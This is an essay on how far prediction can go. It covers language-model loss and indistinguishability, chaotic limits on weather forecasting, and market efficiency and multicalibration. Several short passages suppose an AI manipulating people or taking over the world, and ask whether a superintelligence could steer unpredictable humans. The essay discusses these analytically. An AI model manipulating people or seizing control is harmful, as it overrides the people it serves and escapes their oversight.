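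Yudkowsky also mentions the results sections of scientific papers and news reports of the day's events, which perhaps no person could have predicted. These examples are less clear, because the first half of a paper usually doesn't contain enough evidence to determine the experiment's result.

Even nonsense can be hard to predict. A person can make up the word "mongo" without effort, but a predictor would need a great deal of information about the speaker to give that word a 20% probability beforehand.

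Yudkowsky concludes that the task language models are trained on is harder than being a human. One commenter on the post objected that this comparison makes little sense because human brains also make predictions, such as what the eyes will see next. Making those predictions perfectly, the commenter argued, would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he meant the post only to refute the claim that learning to imitate human text can't produce abilities people lack.

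This narrower conclusion is convincing. Training continues to reward better prediction after a model has reached human level, but that doesn't show how far training will get. Another commenter saw no reason to think that a model of realistic size, with a realistic amount of training text, could ever predict that well. The example of prime numbers doesn't answer this objection, since Yudkowsky accepts that language models won't factor large numbers.

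### A perfect predictor makes people's mistakes

Software usually produces text by picking the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. If the probabilities are perfect, the resulting text contains mistakes as often as human writing does, just as a perfect predictor of a beginner's chess moves would reproduce the beginner's blunders.

This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because predicting an output may take more ability than the output shows. A pupil who always forgets to carry will write that 47 + 38 is 75. To predict this, a model has to identify the mistake in the pupil's earlier sums and work out its effect on the new one, which is harder than adding correctly. But the sampled answer is 75, and someone who saw only that answer could not tell the model from a pupil who can't add. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress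 who guesses which errors a person would make and acts them out, without being as error-prone herself.

A perfect text predictor could therefore have superhuman abilities that never show in ordinary samples. Another commenter pointed out that a text clever enough to manipulate people and take over the world would be a prediction error, because none of the model's human sources would have written it. To get better work than people produce, a user has to do something other than sample faithfully. Always picking the most likely move helped some chess networks outplay the players they learned from, and a user could also prompt the model for work better than any person's.

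A third commenter set out an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a model that predicts the next token very well, but imperfectly, may still write poor long texts. The model learns to continue human writing, but has to continue its own when it generates text. For example, an early version of ChatGPT analysing a chess game might write that a queen had been captured when it hadn't, continue as if this were true, and end up with nonsensical moves. People rarely make such mistakes, so training on human text gives a model little practice at recovering from them.

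A low log loss limits how much more often a model can make a given kind of mistake than people do. If the model's average log loss is *D* nats per token above the lowest possible, the gap for a passage of *n* tokens is *nD*. By Pinsker's inequality, the chance that the passage contains that kind of mistake can then differ between the model and people by at most $\sqrt{nD/2}$. With a gap of 0.001 nats per token, this limit is 22 percentage points for a passage of 100 tokens. It reaches 100 points at 2,000 tokens, where it guarantees nothing, so a model that predicts single tokens almost perfectly may still be far from perfect over a whole chapter.

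### How long a judge would need

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Barnett and Besiroglu use the gap to define "indistinguishable" precisely. They imagine a judge who knows both the true probabilities of human text and the model's, and who must decide whether a human or the model wrote a given text.

The judge starts with even odds. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities for that token, as Bayes's rule requires. When the text is human, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a human author rises by *D* per token on average. The number of tokens needed to reach odds of 100 to 1 is therefore about

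$$k\approx\frac{\ln 100}{D}=\frac{4.6}{D}$$

The judge needs about 460 tokens, or about a page of text, when the gap is 0.01 nats, and about 4,600 when it is 0.001. For Chinchilla, whose gap is 0.16, about 30 tokens would be enough.

Real judges don't know the exact probabilities and miss much of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu represented this with a "slowdown" factor, which they guessed was probably between about 10 and 290. If the factor were 50, a human judge would need about 1,500 tokens to identify Chinchilla.

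The Direct Approach is a method for forecasting how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform society, for example by automating science. It assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If an expert can't tell a model's full-length scientific papers from human ones, the model should be able to do the scientists' work. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues then gives the amount of computation needed to make the model's papers that hard to distinguish.

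This method measures how closely a model's writing resembles human writing, which is very different from measuring superintelligence. A model with a gap of zero would write only as well as people do. If a superintelligence wrote in its own way, readers might be able to tell it from a person within a few sentences. Barnett and Besiroglu note that a program can play Go very well without playing like a person, so they treat their result as an upper bound on the computation needed for human-level performance.

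Passing the test may not even establish human-level competence at science. A model could describe an experiment that nobody carried out and invent its measurements. If those measurements followed the same statistics as real ones, even the ideal judge would find nothing wrong with the text. The paper would still be worthless, because doing the scientists' work requires someone to observe the world.

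Log loss can also miss flaws that a judge would notice at once. If a model writes like a person except that one token in a thousand is a symbol no person would use, its loss on human text is only 0.001 nats above the floor. By the simple formula, the judge would need 4,600 tokens. But the judge can identify the model with certainty from the first strange symbol, which appears after about 1,000 tokens on average. The formula works for the model's own text only if the differences from human text are small and evenly spread.

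The Direct Approach depends on a long extrapolation when used as a forecast. The corrected fit implies that reducing the gap to 0.01 nats would take about 3 × 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 5 million times as many as Chinchilla's training. The original fit implies 3 × 10^32, about 100 times as many, even though the two fits use largely the same experiments. Both fits also describe the loss on general internet text, and the formula for scientific papers might be different.

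The forecast's dates are less useful than its definition of indistinguishability, because they also depend on a guess about how long a text the model must be able to imitate. Barnett and Besiroglu's guesses ranged from about 3,000 tokens to over 140,000. The research group Convergence Analysis varied this length and the slowdown factor within limits it found plausible, and got "wholly different pictures" of future progress. When it put the corrected fit into a version of the forecast, the predicted arrival of transformative AI moved earlier. In a review, Nuño Sempere described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* warns readers not to take its output as the authors' overall view.

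### Models already predict text better than readers

No language model is known to be close to the lowest possible prediction error. But Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, conclude that current models predict the next word much better than human readers do.

People can't easily report a probability for every possible word, so researchers measure human predictions indirectly. In a *cloze* test, many people complete the same unfinished sentence, and the share who choose a word serves as its probability. This works poorly for unlikely words, because researchers would need millions of participants to distinguish two words that almost nobody chooses.

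Another method uses reading speed, since people read predictable words faster. Researchers record how long a reader looks at each word, or how long the reader waits before pressing a key to reveal the next one. They then test how well a model's probabilities explain these times. In early studies, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. From around 2022, studies of more powerful models found the reverse, because those models predicted many words much better than readers did.

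Reading times reflect what ordinary people expect as they read at a normal pace, not how well an expert could predict the next word with an hour to think and a library to consult. The evidence that models are superhuman at next-word prediction is therefore strong for ordinary reading but has little bearing on the best forecasts people could make.

Oh and Linzen attribute the models' advantage mainly to memory. An English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words by age 12, while some models learn from 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A model is therefore likely to have stored facts that many readers don't know, such as that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. Models can also look back at the exact words of a long text, so when a passage is repeated, they predict its words with near certainty and much better than people do.

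Better memory also helps models avoid some difficulties that human readers have. Readers often stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. A model's probabilities suggest only slight difficulty, perhaps because the model can keep several interpretations open at once.

Superhuman next-word prediction did not make language models superhuman in general. In 2022, when studies were starting to find that models predicted text better than people, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, about twice the 34.5% of ordinary people but well below the 89.8% that Hoffmann and colleagues give for experts. A model can predict text better than people by remembering more, even if it reasons less well. A scientist who is very bad at guessing the next word of someone else's paper can also still write an excellent paper.

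### After reinforcement learning

Williamson describes a model that has only learned to predict text as "a strange beast", something like an imperfect compressed copy of the internet. Its output is likely to contain insults, lies and gibberish about as often as the text it learned from does. Developers train it further to make it a useful product, but the leading companies mostly keep the details of that training secret.

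Much of this further training is *reinforcement learning*. The model generates answers, a person or program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One common version also penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. If *p*(*y*) is the original probability of an answer *y*, *R*(*y*) is its score and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

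$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ p(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose people answer a certain question correctly 10% of the time and the original model predicts this perfectly. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and β is 0.25. Training multiplies the relative weight of a correct answer by e^4, or about 55, so the model now answers correctly 86% of the time. It has also become much worse at predicting what people will write, and its average log loss on whether a person's answer is right has risen from 0.33 to 1.78 nats.

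The formula also shows that the result still depends on prediction. An answer with an original probability of one in a million remains very unlikely, and a probability of zero stays at zero. But reinforcement learning can achieve more when an answer has many steps. If a proof takes 20 steps and the original model gets each step right half the time, it completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the proof about 36% of the time.

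People disagree about whether the resulting system is still a next-token predictor. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* responds to readers who see the extra training as just a layer on top of a prediction machine. It argues that on any level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is likewise a predictor of their next sensory input. Some of this dispute is about words. The model still outputs a probability for every token, but after reinforcement learning these probabilities reflect both how humans write and which answers score well, which makes the model partly an agent.

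A reader who reviewed Yudkowsky's post called the question of what a model trained only on human text could do "academic in 2024", because developers had already added so many other kinds of training. Such training may become even more important. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if high-quality text runs out, developers may be able to train models on data the models generate by interacting with simulations and the real world.

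They also list some recent achievements of AI systems, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in a single batch, many in a formal language that lets a computer check the proofs. We can't tell from these results how far text prediction alone would have got, because frontier models combine it with reinforcement learning and outsiders don't know how much each contributes. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, because a computer can check a formal proof in moments, whereas a weather forecast for next month can't be scored until the month is over.

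## The weather: what no amount of intelligence can forecast

The floor under a language model's loss comes from the choices people make when they write. Weather forecasts also have a limit that no amount of intelligence can remove, even though the weather obeys physical laws that scientists know well.

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the situation of every object at one instant, and could analyse it all. For this intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, trace the idea that enough intelligence could master any domain to Laplace. But Laplace's intellect had complete knowledge of the present as well as unlimited computation. If its knowledge were even slightly incomplete, unlimited computation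 might help it much less.

### Errors that double

The weather is *chaotic*, which means that small errors in describing its present state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is 128 times its original size. That takes seven doublings, so the forecast lasts 14 days. Halving the original error allows one more doubling and adds two days. Instruments a million times as accurate would add about 40 days, because a million is roughly 2^20. In general, the forecast lasts for

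$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{E}{e}$$

where *e* is the original error, *E* is the error at which the forecast becomes useless, and *d* is the doubling time. Heninger and Johnson describe this as a logarithmic return on better measurement. To forecast a full year ahead, the forecaster in this example would need instruments almost 10^53 times as accurate.

More computation can remove errors caused by rough calculation, and it may produce a better picture of the atmosphere from the same observations. After that, *e* depends only on the observations.

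### Why better instruments may stop helping

Under the formula, a forecast of any length is at least possible, given good enough instruments. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this may not be true of the atmosphere, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. Palmer (2024), in *The Real Butterfly Effect and Maggoty Apples*, recounts how Lorenz explained the idea in a 1972 talk on whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Lorenz noted that errors in forecasts of large storm systems double about every three days, but errors in the individual clouds inside them double sooner.

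Suppose errors in storms take 7 days to spoil the forecast of the largest weather patterns, errors one size smaller take 3.5 days to spoil the forecast of the storms, and the time keeps halving with each smaller size. Instruments that capture everything down to the size of storms then give a 7-day forecast. Capturing the next size down extends it to 10.5 days, and the one after that to 12.25. The forecast never reaches 14 days, however fine the instruments become.

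Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to calculate a limit of about two weeks for forecasts at the largest scales. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, point out that the model left out important processes, as Lorenz later acknowledged. They also trace the two-week figure back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days.

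### Measuring the horizon

Researchers can't rerun the real atmosphere with one small change, so they run several simulations from almost identical starting conditions and measure how long the results stay similar. According to Vonich and Hakim, the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that cutting the errors in current forecasts' starting conditions by 90% would extend useful forecasts in the mid-latitudes to about 15 days. In other simulations of this kind, the estimated limit was about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

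In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested whether better starting conditions eventually stop improving forecasts. They used ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of physics, to run sets of five simulations for 45 days. The simulations' starting conditions differed by amounts ranging from today's uncertainty down to a thousandth of it. Reducing the differences to about a tenth of today's uncertainty lengthened the forecast steadily, as the doubling formula predicts. Below a tenth, the differences grew faster at the start and the gains shrank, so the forecast length levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

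This is good evidence for Lorenz's argument, though the exact number means little. Selz and Craig chose an arbitrary point at which to call a forecast useless, and all their simulations began on the same day in June 2021. The atmosphere's limit may also differ from the model's.

Forecasters have not reached this limit yet. Heninger and Johnson say that simulations become useless after about 10 days, when historical averages are more accurate. *AI Meets Its Match*, an Eos news article on Selz and Craig's research, explains that measurement errors are still large enough to make the butterfly effect unimportant in practice. A superintelligence could therefore improve on today's forecasts by designing better instruments and perhaps by making better use of existing observations.

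### Thirty-day forecasts, after the fact

Vonich and Hakim think the limit for forecasting large weather patterns may be about twice as far away. They used GraphCast, Google's machine-learning weather model, which was trained on decades of past weather. They started it from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations, and compared its forecast with what the weather then did. Next they calculated how each number in the starting conditions had contributed to the error, and adjusted all of them slightly. They repeated this hundreds of times, gradually extending the period that the forecast had to match.

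They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such data and reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86%, and by 77% in the worst case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim matched the forecast to 32 days of weather. These forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as the unadjusted ones were on day 5. By a common standard, they stayed useful for 27.5 days, and they still showed some detectable skill at 33 days.

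This method can't forecast next month's weather, because it needs that weather as an input. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find the right starting conditions in advance, and Voosen (2025), in *30-day forecast?*, notes that the tests used only historical data. Vonich and Hakim claim that such starting conditions exist, which would be surprising if the atmosphere's large patterns became unpredictable after two weeks.

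A toy model shows why the existence of a starting number that gives the right forecast proves little about whether anyone could have predicted the weather. The model starts with a number between 0 and 1. Each day, it forecasts rain if the number is at least one half, then doubles the number and drops any whole part. Starting from 0.40625, the forecast is dry, wet, wet, dry, wet. For any sequence of wet and dry days, even one generated by coin tosses, some starting number produces exactly that sequence. Someone who already knows the results of thirty tosses can find a number that "forecasts" all of them, although nobody could have predicted any of them in advance.

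Vonich and Hakim's result is stronger evidence than this, since they had much less freedom to make the forecast fit. In the 32-day experiment, they could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as the forecast had to match. Still, the adjustments might have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. More accurate starting conditions should help any good model, so Vonich and Hakim gave their adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model with a different design. At four days, the adjustments cut GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%.

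In a follow-up, Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. They used 36 starting times from 2017:

| What they adjusted to match the weather | Reduction in error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting conditions | 79% |
| The model | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| The model, separately for each day | 87% |

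Changing the model worked about as well as changing the starting conditions, so we can't tell from the improvement which of them was wrong. When Vonich and Hakim kept only the changes to the starting conditions that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, its improvement rose from 14% to 21%. Some of the correction is therefore probably real, although this test also relied on knowing the later weather. They now say they are less certain that the 30-day result shows a longer limit, because of the risk of overfitting, meaning adjustments that fit one stretch of weather without capturing anything general.

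Selz and Craig have a different objection. None of the six machine-learning models they tested, including GraphCast, reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, the useful range of forecasts kept growing as the starting errors shrank, as if there were no limit. Others showed a limit, but only because rounding errors in the computer acted as random noise. They conclude that conventional models are more reliable on this subject. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere and not just another run of the same model. If so, errors in clouds may affect the largest weather patterns only weakly, and the missing butterfly effect may not be a defect.

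Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer an explanation for both the models' accuracy and the missing butterfly effect. The training data leave out small, fast processes, so the models learn how those processes affect large patterns on average, but not how quickly errors in the small processes grow. Pangu-Weather has versions that forecast in time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and its small errors grow slowly. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grow in a way much closer to what Lorenz described, but the forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days.

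The comparison is imperfect because the one-hour version also has 24 times as many chances to make a mistake. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simple mathematical system, where they could control which details the model received. A model that predicts large weather patterns well may therefore simulate the atmosphere poorly, and be a poor guide to how far ahead anyone could forecast.

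The dispute is about whether useful forecasts of large patterns could reach two weeks or a month. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) suggests reconciling the two positions by applying the two-week limit to the complete state of the atmosphere, while some slow patterns stay predictable for longer. Nobody in the dispute offers a way to forecast rain on a particular afternoon next year. The best available forecast for that afternoon is close to the historical average. A superintelligence would do no better than an almanac, but it would still count as a superintelligence because no better forecast is possible.

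### From pinball to brains

Heninger and Johnson generalise from the weather to argue that some tasks have a "low ceiling", meaning that even a superintelligence could not do them well. They define a superintelligence as a system with as much intelligence and computing power as the laws of physics permit, so any ceiling they find would also apply to lesser systems.

Heninger's simplest example is pinball, and a rough calculation shows how quickly prediction fails. Suppose the ball travels 10 centimetres between round bumpers, and the radius of a bumper plus that of the ball is 5 centimetres. A ball that hits the bumper 1 millimetre off centre leaves at a slightly different angle and arrives at the next bumper about 5 millimetres off. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. If a player knew the ball's position to within the width of an atom, the error would grow as large as a bumper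 after about a dozen bounces. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would let the player predict about four more bounces. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the motion of an object, and for a ball weighing 80 grams, it would make prediction impossible after about 20 bounces.

These limits on predicting the ball's exact path follow from geometry and physics, so no amount of intelligence can remove them. Heninger and Johnson note that someone can still predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems, such as how often the ball will hit each bumper over a long game. In more complicated systems, the statistics themselves may change unpredictably.

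Heninger and Johnson's argument is much less complete for the human brain. They cite evidence that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can behave chaotically, but the same neurons can also behave non-chaotically. They say nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether uncertainty grows all the way from atoms to behaviour without being damped. They think it likely that some important human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, and plausible that some human abilities depend on amplified atomic uncertainty. Their essay opens more confidently, listing predictions about the brain among the tasks that have a ceiling.

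*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* tentatively concludes that an unpredictable person might be harder for a superintelligence to manipulate, and that an exact computer copy of a brain might be much harder to build. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that people already manipulate each other without predicting each other's behaviour in detail. Another argued that a random number generator could replace any useful effect of chaos in the brain, so chaos would not stop engineers from building a machine with the same abilities. Both replies are persuasive. A salesman can influence a customer without knowing the customer's next thought, and an artificial mind could match human abilities without having the same thoughts as any particular person.

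### Steering in place of forecasting

The main reply in that discussion is that intelligence is useful for more than forecasting. For example, people build roofs without being able to predict whether it will rain on a given day next year. One commenter noted that an expert pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it, away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. Another suggested that anyone with a trustworthy superintelligent adviser should ask it for plans that don't depend on forecasting unpredictable events.

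A roof works in any weather, so its builder doesn't need a forecast. An agent can also prevent errors from growing, and chaos can make this easier because small pushes have large effects.

Suppose a system's distance from where its controller wants it doubles every day, and the system is out of control once the distance reaches 1. The controller can measure the distance to within 0.01. If the system starts 0.01 away and the controller does nothing, it is out of control within seven days. If the controller instead measures every morning and pushes the system back by the measured distance, at most 0.01 remains, which grows to at most 0.02 by the next morning. No push needs to be larger than 0.03, and after a year the system is still within 0.02 of its target. The controller can predict this result on the first day, even though nobody can list the year's pushes in advance, since each one depends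 on that morning's measurement.

One commenter objected that an agent cannot control anything beyond its ability to predict. In this example, the objection holds for each push but not for the whole year, because the controller only has to predict each push's effect by the next morning. Repeated one-day predictions are enough to control the system indefinitely.

But another commenter pointed out that a chaotic system stops doing what its controller wants once the controller loses contact with it. If the controller in the example misses a week of corrections, the leftover error of 0.01 can grow to 1.28. The commenter added that if a superintelligence needed constant contact to keep influencing a person, a retreat into nature might clear the person's mind.

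The corrections must also come faster than the errors grow, which makes the weather very hard to steer. Selz and Craig report that tiny differences can completely change the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. To keep the weather on a chosen course, a controller might have to measure and nudge clouds all over the world several times a day, which would cost much more than building roofs.

### Where unpredictability still lowers the return on intelligence

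*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) examines the argument that, past some point, extra intelligence brings little benefit. In an unpredictable environment, a planner has to consider more possibilities the further ahead it looks. If each step of a plan has three possible outcomes, a 20-step plan can unfold in about 3.5 billion ways. Noise also builds up, so for many kinds of forecast, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements. Sotala expects similar limits on predictions about human societies.

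Steering avoids much of this computation. An agent that sees how each step turned out can ignore the branches that didn't happen. If it needs to look only three steps ahead, it considers 27 courses at each step, or 540 over the whole plan.

This doesn't work when the agent has to commit before it sees any results. Someone who designs a spacecraft that nobody can repair, or a pension system whose faults will appear in forty years, needs a forecast that reaches that far or a design that works in almost any future. Such designs usually have a drawback, like having to carry an umbrella on dry days.

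Steering is also harder when other agents resist. An opponent who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors wins, loses and draws equally often against anyone, so even a superintelligence would only break even on average. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion similarly argued that agents could make it very hard for a small push to build up into a lasting effect if they based their decisions on randomness that a superintelligence can't influence.

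Sotala concludes that the limits on prediction are real, but that their existence doesn't show that people are near them. Weather forecasting supports this, since today's forecasts fail several days short of most estimates of the limit. Sotala also cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which listed weather forecasters and chess masters among the professions with good expert performance, and stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists among those with poor performance. Forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right. Poor feedback may explain some of the failure in the second group, and a system that learned from far more cases might do better, unless the outcomes are mostly chance.

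A predictor could supply the forecasts for steering, because its owner can ask for a new forecast every morning. Each forecast needs to reach only as far as the next correction, perhaps one day ahead, but the owner still has to make the correction.

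## Market prices and AI forecasters: predictions that nobody can improve on

Meteorologists can estimate how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather. Nobody has a comparable estimate for elections, wars or company profits, so it is hard to know how close forecasts of them are to the best possible. It is easier to find out whether a particular observer could improve on those forecasts.

### Wrong in an unpredictable direction

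Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent *epistemically efficient* relative to you in some domain if you cannot predict which way its estimates there will be wrong. The article bases this idea on the price of a heavily traded share.

Suppose a company is waiting for the results of a drug trial. Its shares will be worth $150 if the drug works and $50 if it doesn't. Everyone thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so the price is $100. That price is certain to be wrong by $50, but nobody who accepts those odds can expect to profit by buying or selling, because the shares are as likely to rise by $50 as to fall by $50.

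Trading removes pricing errors that people can predict. In a supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he likes Super Mario. The sellers already know about Super Mario. If they didn't, the first fund to learn about it would have bought shares until the price reflected that information. Economists call this idea the efficient market hypothesis, though Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer "inexploitable prices", since the claim is only that such prices are hard to exploit.

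The standard depends on the observer. A scientist who has already seen that the drug works knows that $100 is too low, so the price isn't efficient relative to that scientist. In the umbrella example, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is efficient relative to a person who never looks at the sky. So epistemic efficiency doesn't require unlimited computation or knowledge, and relative to a badly informed observer it requires almost no ability. It is demanding when the observer is all of humanity and the domain is everything. Arbital describes an agent whose estimates and strategies are both efficient in that sense as "almost surely superintelligent".

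Being more accurate than someone is not enough to be efficient relative to them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a moderately better chess player will usually beat you but still make some blunders that you correctly recognize.

A comment on the Arbital entry argues that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task, because if people could predict one of its errors, it could predict the error too and correct it. This assumes that looking for errors takes no effort. A system with limited computation might reasonably not look for a small bias if finding it would take more effort than it was worth, and somebody with time to spare might find it first.

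### A market cannot design a power station

*Instrumental efficiency* is the equivalent for strategies. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy serves its own goals at least as well as any you can think of. For example, an amateur who sees a strong chess program make a strange move should conclude that the move is better than it looks.

Markets have no such property, because prices don't choose anything. Arbital's example is the design of a new type of nuclear power station, cooled by liquid fluoride salts. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market and get back a design that no engineer could improve on. Engineers would still have to draw the designs, but a market could help to choose between them, since traders could bet on what the company would be worth if it built each one.

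Companies often make bad choices. Arbital notes that share prices commonly jump when a company fires its chief executive, because many traders had known for years that the executive was a mistake. The price already reflected the mistake, so the traders couldn't profit from knowing about it, and they had no power to correct it. A company can therefore keep a poor strategy for years, even when an accurate public prediction shows that the strategy is poor.

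### Does anything change at that point?

In the comments on the entry, Paul Christiano objected that efficiency is sufficient for many of the interesting consequences of superintelligence but necessary for almost none of them. Being efficient relative to someone roughly means being smarter than they are in every way. He saw no sudden change at that threshold in an AI system's safety or economic value, only in how hard it is for people to contribute anything useful. Yudkowsky had used efficiency to argue that corporations are not superintelligences. Christiano thought this missed the point of the comparison, since organisations can also pursue goals that nobody intended.

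Yudkowsky replied that we can plausibly expect efficiency from enough cognitive power, with precedents in market prices and in games. Assuming efficiency also gives a reason to doubt predictions that a very capable AI will follow an obviously flawed plan, because if a person can see the flaw, the AI should see it too. He conceded that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do, but said that an AI that wasn't efficient in any domain couldn't even play superhuman chess. That claim is hard to reconcile with his own entry, which says that programs far better than any person still made some moves that people could rightly suspect were mistakes.

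Christiano's objection seems right about what superintelligence means. A system that far outperformed people at virtually every task would be superintelligent even if a statistician found that it overestimated rainfall by 1%. Yudkowsky's reply is a good defence of efficiency as a rule for reasoning about such systems, but it doesn't show that a system must be efficient to be dangerous or useful.

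### Testing a predictor for systematic errors

Computer scientists have developed a more exact standard that resembles epistemic efficiency. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as *multicalibration*. Ordinary calibration checks all the days with a 30% forecast together. Multicalibration also checks them within many overlapping groups, such as days with a dark sky or days in March. A predictor *p* passes if

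$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,c(x)\,(y-v)\ \big|\ p(x)=v\,\big]\Big|\ \le\ \alpha\qquad\text{for every test } c \text{ in } C \text{ and every forecast } v$$

- $x$ is what the tests can see about a case, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.
- $c$ is a test from a fixed class $C$. For example, $c(x)$ could be 1 on days with a dark sky and 0 on other days.
- $\alpha$ is a small tolerance.

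The forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but fails if $C$ includes a test that uses the sky's appearance, because it rains on far more than 30% of the days when the sky is dark.

The formula can also be read in terms of trading. Suppose a share pays $1 if it rains, and the forecast is its price. Someone who buys $c(x)$ shares each day makes an average profit equal to the quantity between the bars. So a predictor is multicalibrated when no trading rule in the class, whether it buys or sells, makes more than a negligible profit against its forecasts. The analogy to an efficient market is informal, and no published theorem seems to connect multicalibration to Arbital's definition. The observer in Arbital's definition may also use any reasoning, whereas multicalibration covers only the rules in a class $C$ fixed in advance.

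To build such a predictor, a program can look for a test that the forecasts fail, correct the forecasts and repeat. This procedure must end. Suppose the program corrects only groups that make up at least 1% of days and whose forecasts are off by at least 5 percentage points. Each correction then lowers the average squared error by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. The constant 30% forecast starts with an average squared error of 0.21, so the program makes at most 8,400 corrections. Finding the failures takes the most computation, since a rich class of tests can contain far more than anyone could try one by one.

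In 2021, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another version of the standard, called *outcome indistinguishability*. A tester receives either the real record of wet and dry days or an invented one, in which a computer chose each day's weather at random using the forecast's probability of rain. The predictor passes if no tester in a given class can tell the two records apart much better than by guessing. These testers are like the judge that Barnett and Besiroglu imagined for language models, but they have limited abilities and don't know the true probabilities.

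Dwork and colleagues distinguished four levels of access to a predictor. A tester may see only the cases and outcomes, may also see the forecast for each case, may query the predictor about other cases, or may read its program. Passing the tests at the second level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. Testers with more access can detect more flaws, so they argued that auditors of risk-scoring software need to be able to query it, not just read its past scores.

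### One predictor, many decisions

Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues showed in 2021 why this matters for decisions. They defined an *omnipredictor* as a single predictor that serves many decision-makers, each with different losses, about as well as the best rule in a comparison class would serve each of them. In symbols, for every loss function ℓ in some family,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(y,\,a_\ell(p(x))\big)\big]\ \le\ \min_{c\in C}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(y,\,c(x)\big)\big]+\varepsilon$$

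Here $c$ is a rule that goes directly from the facts to an action, and $a_\ell(v)$ is the action with the lowest expected loss if the event has probability $v$. Each decision-maker needs only the forecast and their own losses.

The theorem says that any predictor that is multicalibrated for $C$ is an omnipredictor for $C$, under these conditions:

- The outcome is yes or no, and the loss depends only on the outcome and the action.
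- The loss is convex in the action, which roughly means that a compromise between two actions is never worse than the average of the two. It also cannot change too steeply. A choice between two options meets both conditions if we treat tossing a coin between them as the compromise.
- Future cases come from the same source as the ones used for testing.

The proof is short for a choice between two options. Suppose someone following a rule in the class takes an umbrella on some of the days with a 40% forecast of rain and leaves it at home on the others. Because the predictor passed the tests, it rains on about 40% of the days in each group. The same option is therefore best for both groups, so there is no gain from treating them differently.

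Suppose a barometer splits the umbrella example's 60% days into two equally common kinds, one with a 40% chance of rain and one with an 80% chance. The forecast is now 10% on three days in five, 40% on one and 80% on the other. As before, carrying the umbrella is worth 8 to a walker, and going without is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, so the walker should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 20%. A stallholder can stay at home, which is worth 5, or open the stall, which is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, so the stallholder should stay at home when the chance of rain is above 50%.

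| What the forecast uses | Walker's average | Stallholder's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (30% every day) | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| The sky | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| The sky and the barometer | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| The sky, the barometer and the wind | 8.8 | 7.9 |

The barometer doesn't help the walker, who takes the umbrella whether the chance of rain is 40% or 80%. A system trained only to advise the walker would not need to distinguish between those days, and the stallholder who relied on it would get 7.4. With the full forecast, each of them does as well as with the best rule that uses the sky and the barometer.

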